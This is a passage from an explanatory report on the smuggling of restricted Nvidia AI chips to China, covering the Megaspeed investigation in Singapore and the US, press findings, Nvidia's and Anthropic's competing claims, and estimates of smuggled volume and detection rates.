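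According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about server purchases. The ministry says Singapore learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June 2025, when BIS carried out a post-shipment verification there.

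The check was voluntary, and Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, attended. American agents and Singapore police both interviewed her, and the police took her passport because she lived abroad. Neither government said in its statement whether the inspectors found the servers they were looking for.

The Justice Department then took the lead in the American criminal investigation. Accounts of how that happened differ. The Taiwanese news article *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce's investigation stopped in 2025 after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators and claimed to have the approval of senior Commerce officials. Commerce officials said the senior officials had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia and had not interfered. The joint statement says only that the handover followed the June check.

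In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, Singapore police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They did find that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back, and she left on 26 February.

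The finding covers only Huang. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. The ministry said that companies under investigation bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and that police were looking into whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. Servers in the Aperia case also went through Singapore to Malaysia first, but the ministry did not name the buyers or say that the two cases involved the same servers.

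On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The department cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to the rule as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Officials will presume that licence applications should be refused. The department did not state in the rule that any diversion took place, which chips were involved or where they went, although some news reports say that the US has accused Megaspeed of diverting chips to China.

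Press reports describe one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The rule names no parent company. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to protect its rights.

Nvidia had put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list 17 months before this listing, so the new restriction matters mainly for purchases from other suppliers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It also says that Huang left on 30 August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation.

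### The dispute over cooperation

Singapore's police say they could not rely on the companies' local declarations and needed to compare them with records from the places the servers came from and went to. The Ministry of Home Affairs said on 12 November 2026 that Super Micro had relevant information but gave only "limited cooperation". Singapore raised this with American officials on 7 July 2025 and has repeated its request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025. It says it has received little information or help.

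Super Micro rejected the complaint, telling Gerut that it had engaged with every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed "is not, and has never been" its customer. Its servers could still have reached Megaspeed through another buyer. Super Micro's records could also be relevant to other companies in Singapore's wider investigation, including Aperia, which allegedly lied to Super Micro.

*Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the US State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not respond, and the Justice Department pointed to its announcement of the New York case against people linked to Super Micro. Five days after Singapore's complaint, the Justice and Commerce departments mentioned Singapore's part in the June 2025 check in their joint statement but did not address the request for help. They may have had reasons to withhold evidence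 from a live criminal investigation, but they did not give any.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, discussed the case in Washington with US Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau, and both sides agreed to keep talking. After the Entity List announcement, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was still investigating whether Megaspeed had broken its laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

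## Press investigations, Anthropic's anecdotes and estimates of the total

Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators found and prosecutors chose to charge. Journalists supplied most of the evidence about the rest, often by talking to people who sell the chips in China. Researchers based their estimates of the whole trade partly on those reports.

### What journalists found

The earliest reports described small lots. In 2023 Reuters reported that A100s were on sale in Shenzhen's electronics markets. According to TechPowerUp, sellers in Hong Kong and mainland China said small shipments were easy to get, from surplus North American stock or from companies in India, Taiwan and Singapore. Buyers got no warranty or support.

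That account relied on traders' claims. According to Notebookcheck, Reuters reported in January 2024 that tender records showed Chinese companies, universities and government bodies had bought small numbers of A100s, A800s, H100s and H800s from largely unknown suppliers. Tender records are better evidence than traders' claims because they aren't written to attract customers. But they don't show when a chip entered China, and some of these chips may have arrived lawfully before the rules changed.

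In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online and contacted 25 of them, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power behind AI. TweakTown reported that one Singapore-based broker turned down large orders to keep his deals anonymous.

In *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* (New York Times, August 2024), Swanson and Fu described a Shenzhen vendor who promised delivery in two weeks and another whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A third business owner said he had just moved servers with more than 2,000 Nvidia chips from Hong Kong to the mainland, and showed photos and a message to his supplier arranging the $103 million delivery. These support his story, but much less than a contract or a customs record would. The reporters had firmer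 evidence about buyers. With C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that analyses public records, they found procurement documents showing that more than a dozen state-affiliated bodies had bought restricted chips.

The same month, The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (2024) explained how an electric appliance company in eastern China placed the $120 million order for H100s. A broker in Malaysia had the company set up a Malaysian shell company that hid its Chinese parent. The broker, who called himself William, said the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, according to a passage Epoch AI quotes.

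Inspections may not prevent smuggling if the chips are moved afterwards. In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's summary, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), data centres in other countries installed the chips, passed inspection by server companies, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. The summary does not name the countries, and the allegation, though serious, is weakly documented.

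The best-documented press investigation is the Financial Times' report of July 2025, which drew on dozens of sales contracts and company filings and on interviews with people with direct knowledge of the deals. It concluded that more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20. The B200 was the most widely available of these chips. One distributor, Gate of the Era, handled nearly $400 million in sales, at up to $500,000 for a ready-built rack, according to Business Today (2025).

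Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) makes clear that the billion dollars was an estimate based on those contracts. Contracts between Chinese companies show a market inside China but may not show much about how the goods got there. The report did not accuse Nvidia, Super Micro or Asus of involvement. It gained some support in March 2026, when American prosecutors alleged that $510 million worth of Super Micro servers had been diverted during the same period, spring 2025.

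Trade records show much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the records named, so it would have missed the GPUs that the Texas network labeled as "adapters".

### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that he saw no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He argued that Nvidia's servers weigh nearly two tons and are easy to track. He was presumably describing the largest systems, which have 72 GPUs, but Hsu's courier had collected boards of up to eight GPUs and put them on a plane.

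Quartz reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told lawmakers the opposite that year: "It's happening. It's a fact." In July, Nvidia repeated that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. By then the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records, and Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. Nvidia therefore had more reason to suspect diversion than its statement suggested, though this doesn't prove that diversion occurred.

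Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Chinese companies planned to install about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in desert data centres, mostly in Xinjiang. Bloomberg relied on investment approvals, tenders and company filings, which show plans rather than deliveries. US officials doubted the plans and estimated that China had about 25,000 restricted chips, according to Invezz (2025).

That figure now looks low. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case into about 80,000 GPUs. At the same price per GPU, the $510 million worth that prosecutors say was diverted would contain about 16,000. If the charges are right, one group sent China nearly two-thirds of the officials' total in a few weeks.

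In a letter after those charges, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren disputed Huang's denials and urged the commerce secretary to suspend export licences for advanced Nvidia chips, Tom's Hardware reported.

### Anthropic's examples

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, urged the Commerce Department on 29 April 2025 to keep the diffusion rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists several smuggling cases, each with a footnote, but most of the footnotes do not support Anthropic's point.

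Anthropic wrote that smugglers had evaded export controls by "hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps". It cited a December 2022 Tom's Hardware article, *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*, which reports that Chinese customs officers stopped one woman at Zhuhai as she returned from Macau with 202 Intel processors and nine iPhones under a silicone belly. The processors were Alder Lake chips, which are made for ordinary PCs and were not covered by the AI chip controls. The iPhones suggest she was trying to avoid import taxes.

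The lobster case did involve graphics cards. On 28 April 2023, officers at the bridge from Hong Kong to Zhuhai and Macau searched a car that the driver had declared empty and found 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 "high-value computer display cards" (Hong Kong Customs, 2023). Customs valued the whole haul at about HK$600,000 ($76,500), so the cards were worth at most about $1,100 each on average.

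Officials did not name the model. The Register, a technology news site, thought the cards in the official photograph were Nvidia Quadro K2200s, which have 640 processing cores and 4 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster*. Nvidia launched that card in 2014, and it sold for about $160, according to PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs*. At a clock speed of about one gigahertz, its cores can perform roughly 1.3 trillion 32-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance of about 40. If The Register identified the model correctly, the cards were far below the export-control threshold at the time, which was 4,800.

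Anthropic also described "53,000 banned American chips" worth $12 million that a South Korean company had sent to China. Anthropic's source, the Tom's Hardware article *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*, says they were analog-to-digital converters. South Korea required an export permit for them because of their possible military uses. They cost about $226 each, around 1% of what Hsu paid Lenovo per GPU. The shipments began in August 2020, more than two years before the first AI chip controls.

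The Korean case resembles GPU smuggling in its method. According to Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Dealer Company Smuggling 'Semiconductor IC Chips' to China Caught by Customs*, the dealer colluded with a telecoms equipment maker that could buy the chips legitimately. The equipment maker ordered more than it needed, and the dealer flew the surplus to China disguised as samples. The Korea Times' *2 Koreans caught for suspected smuggling of US chips to China* (2024) reported 144 shipments in three years.

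Anthropic's most consequential error was to attribute a media report about DeepSeek to Singapore's prosecutors. It wrote that they had alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers to DeepSeek, and cited a Reuters article. In that article, republished by The Edge Malaysia as *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025), prosecutors describe servers supplied to Malaysia, while the link to DeepSeek comes from Singapore's media.

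Anthropic's final claim, that several smuggling operations regularly handled deals worth more than $100 million, has better support. Anthropic cited The Information's investigation but gave the wrong author and date. Epoch AI lists brokers with reported sales of $103 million, $120 million and $230 million, though "regularly" is a strong word for so few deals.

Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a public summary of the comment, repeated the anecdotes about baby bumps and lobsters. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, reported Nvidia's reply that American firms should not "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in those ways. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators. Anthropic answered that national security mattered more than any company's interest and that shell companies and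 smuggling were well documented.

Both seizures happened, so Nvidia was wrong if it meant that Anthropic had invented them, but it was right that neither shows anyone smuggling AI servers. Anthropic was right about the larger point, since Hsu and Sun have both pleaded guilty to schemes that depended on false buyers. Anthropic could have made that case using only reporting by The Information and the New York Times. Both companies also had money at stake, because the diffusion rule would have limited Nvidia's sales abroad and hindered Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

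### How researchers estimated the total

CNAS reached its median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 by modelling two routes. In one, shell companies buy chips in small quantities from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies, buy large quantities directly from chip or server makers and send some on to China.

CNAS also estimated from its 132 online listings that sellers had about 100,000 H100s in stock. This estimate is a poor check on the model because CNAS calls the listing data "patchy and likely unreliable", and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

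Epoch AI counts computing power rather than chips. Its unit, the H100-equivalent, rates each chip against an H100 by the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and an A100 as about a third of one. The group made two estimates and combined them.

For the first, Epoch listed reported and alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90% of that. The Super Micro case contributes 141,000, because Epoch counts all $2.5 billion of servers, not just the $510 million. Megaspeed contributes 111,000, although it faces no charges. That number comes from Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, or some may have been at sites Nvidia did not check.

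Epoch's model allows for these doubts. It treats anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips as smuggled, counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and applies a further discount for false reports. It then scales up the total, assuming that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of the trade, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the top of that range as 60%. The median estimate is about 530,000.

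The second estimate starts from sellers in China. Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and raises the upper limit for the months of the H20 ban. It then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the vendors, which gives a median of about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

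ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, put the total at 452,000. The ChinaTalk, CNAS and Epoch estimates are similar, but they only weakly confirm one another because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch borrowed CNAS's assumptions about vendors and their sales. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, the other two estimates are wrong as well.

Adding these numbers together could count some chips twice. Epoch converts the Financial Times' $1 billion into about 44,000 H100-equivalents, but some of these were probably in Super Micro servers from the New York case. Epoch says it can't tell how many. It avoids most of the double counting by treating diversion and resale as two measurements of the same chips and averaging them. Epoch's total also covers 2024, so adding the CNAS figure to it would count that year twice.

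### How often smugglers were caught

Epoch's range, used as the total, allows rough estimates of the share of goods that officers seized, the share that prosecutors later included in charges, and the share that anyone traced.

| Measure | H100-equivalents | If 290,000 reached China | If 660,000 did | If 1.6 million did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seized or stopped in transit | about 2,000 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
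| Charged, counting $510 million of Super Micro servers | about 48,000 | 17% | 7% | 3% |
| Charged, counting all $2.5 billion | about 160,000 | 55% | 24% | 10% |
| Traced by prosecutors or journalists | about 300,000 | 103% | 45% | 19% |

The seizure figure of 2,000 GPUs is deliberately high. According to accounts of the American cases, agents stopped about 1,200 GPUs, most of them in the Texas case. In the Florida case, law enforcement disrupted shipments of 50 H200s and ten computers with H100s, according to Fortune (2025), after 400 A100s had allegedly reached China. Rounding up to 2,000 allows for the servers intercepted in Taiwan and some A100s for which investigators gave no number. Agents may also have made seizures they did not announce. Adding the roughly 4,800 GPUs in the Georgia order that suppliers refused would raise the middle estimate to only 1%.

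The charged rate depends mostly on the Super Micro case. It also includes about 15,600 H100-equivalents from Singapore, where prosecutors have not alleged that any chips reached China. Lui was arrested after Epoch's study. At $25,000 per GPU, the $300 million in his case would add about 12,000 GPUs, or two percentage points to the middle estimate.

The traced rate, which is the easiest to mistake for a capture rate, also counts Megaspeed's missing chips and chips linked to brokers who spoke to reporters and may never have been arrested. It exceeds 100% under the low estimate of the total, which is possible only because some of the traced chips may never have reached China. The 45% figure is not an independent measure of detection, because Epoch calculated the 660,000 partly by assuming a detection rate. Epoch based that assumption on detection rates for other crimes, including about 25% for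 tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud.

These percentages count chips rather than smugglers, so one very large case can raise the rate even if hundreds of small traders escape. They therefore don't show a single smuggler's chance of being caught. They also leave out cases still under investigation. The Super Micro charges came almost a year after the alleged shipments of spring 2025, and prosecutors may still bring more cases over chips smuggled that year.

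The risk of being caught also builds up with each shipment. If officers had a 2% chance of stopping any one shipment, a smuggler who sent 21, the number prosecutors attribute to ALX, would have about a 35% chance of losing at least one. Once investigators have one shipment, they can use phones, invoices and bank records to find the earlier ones, so a smuggler can deliver nearly all of the chips and still be prosecuted.
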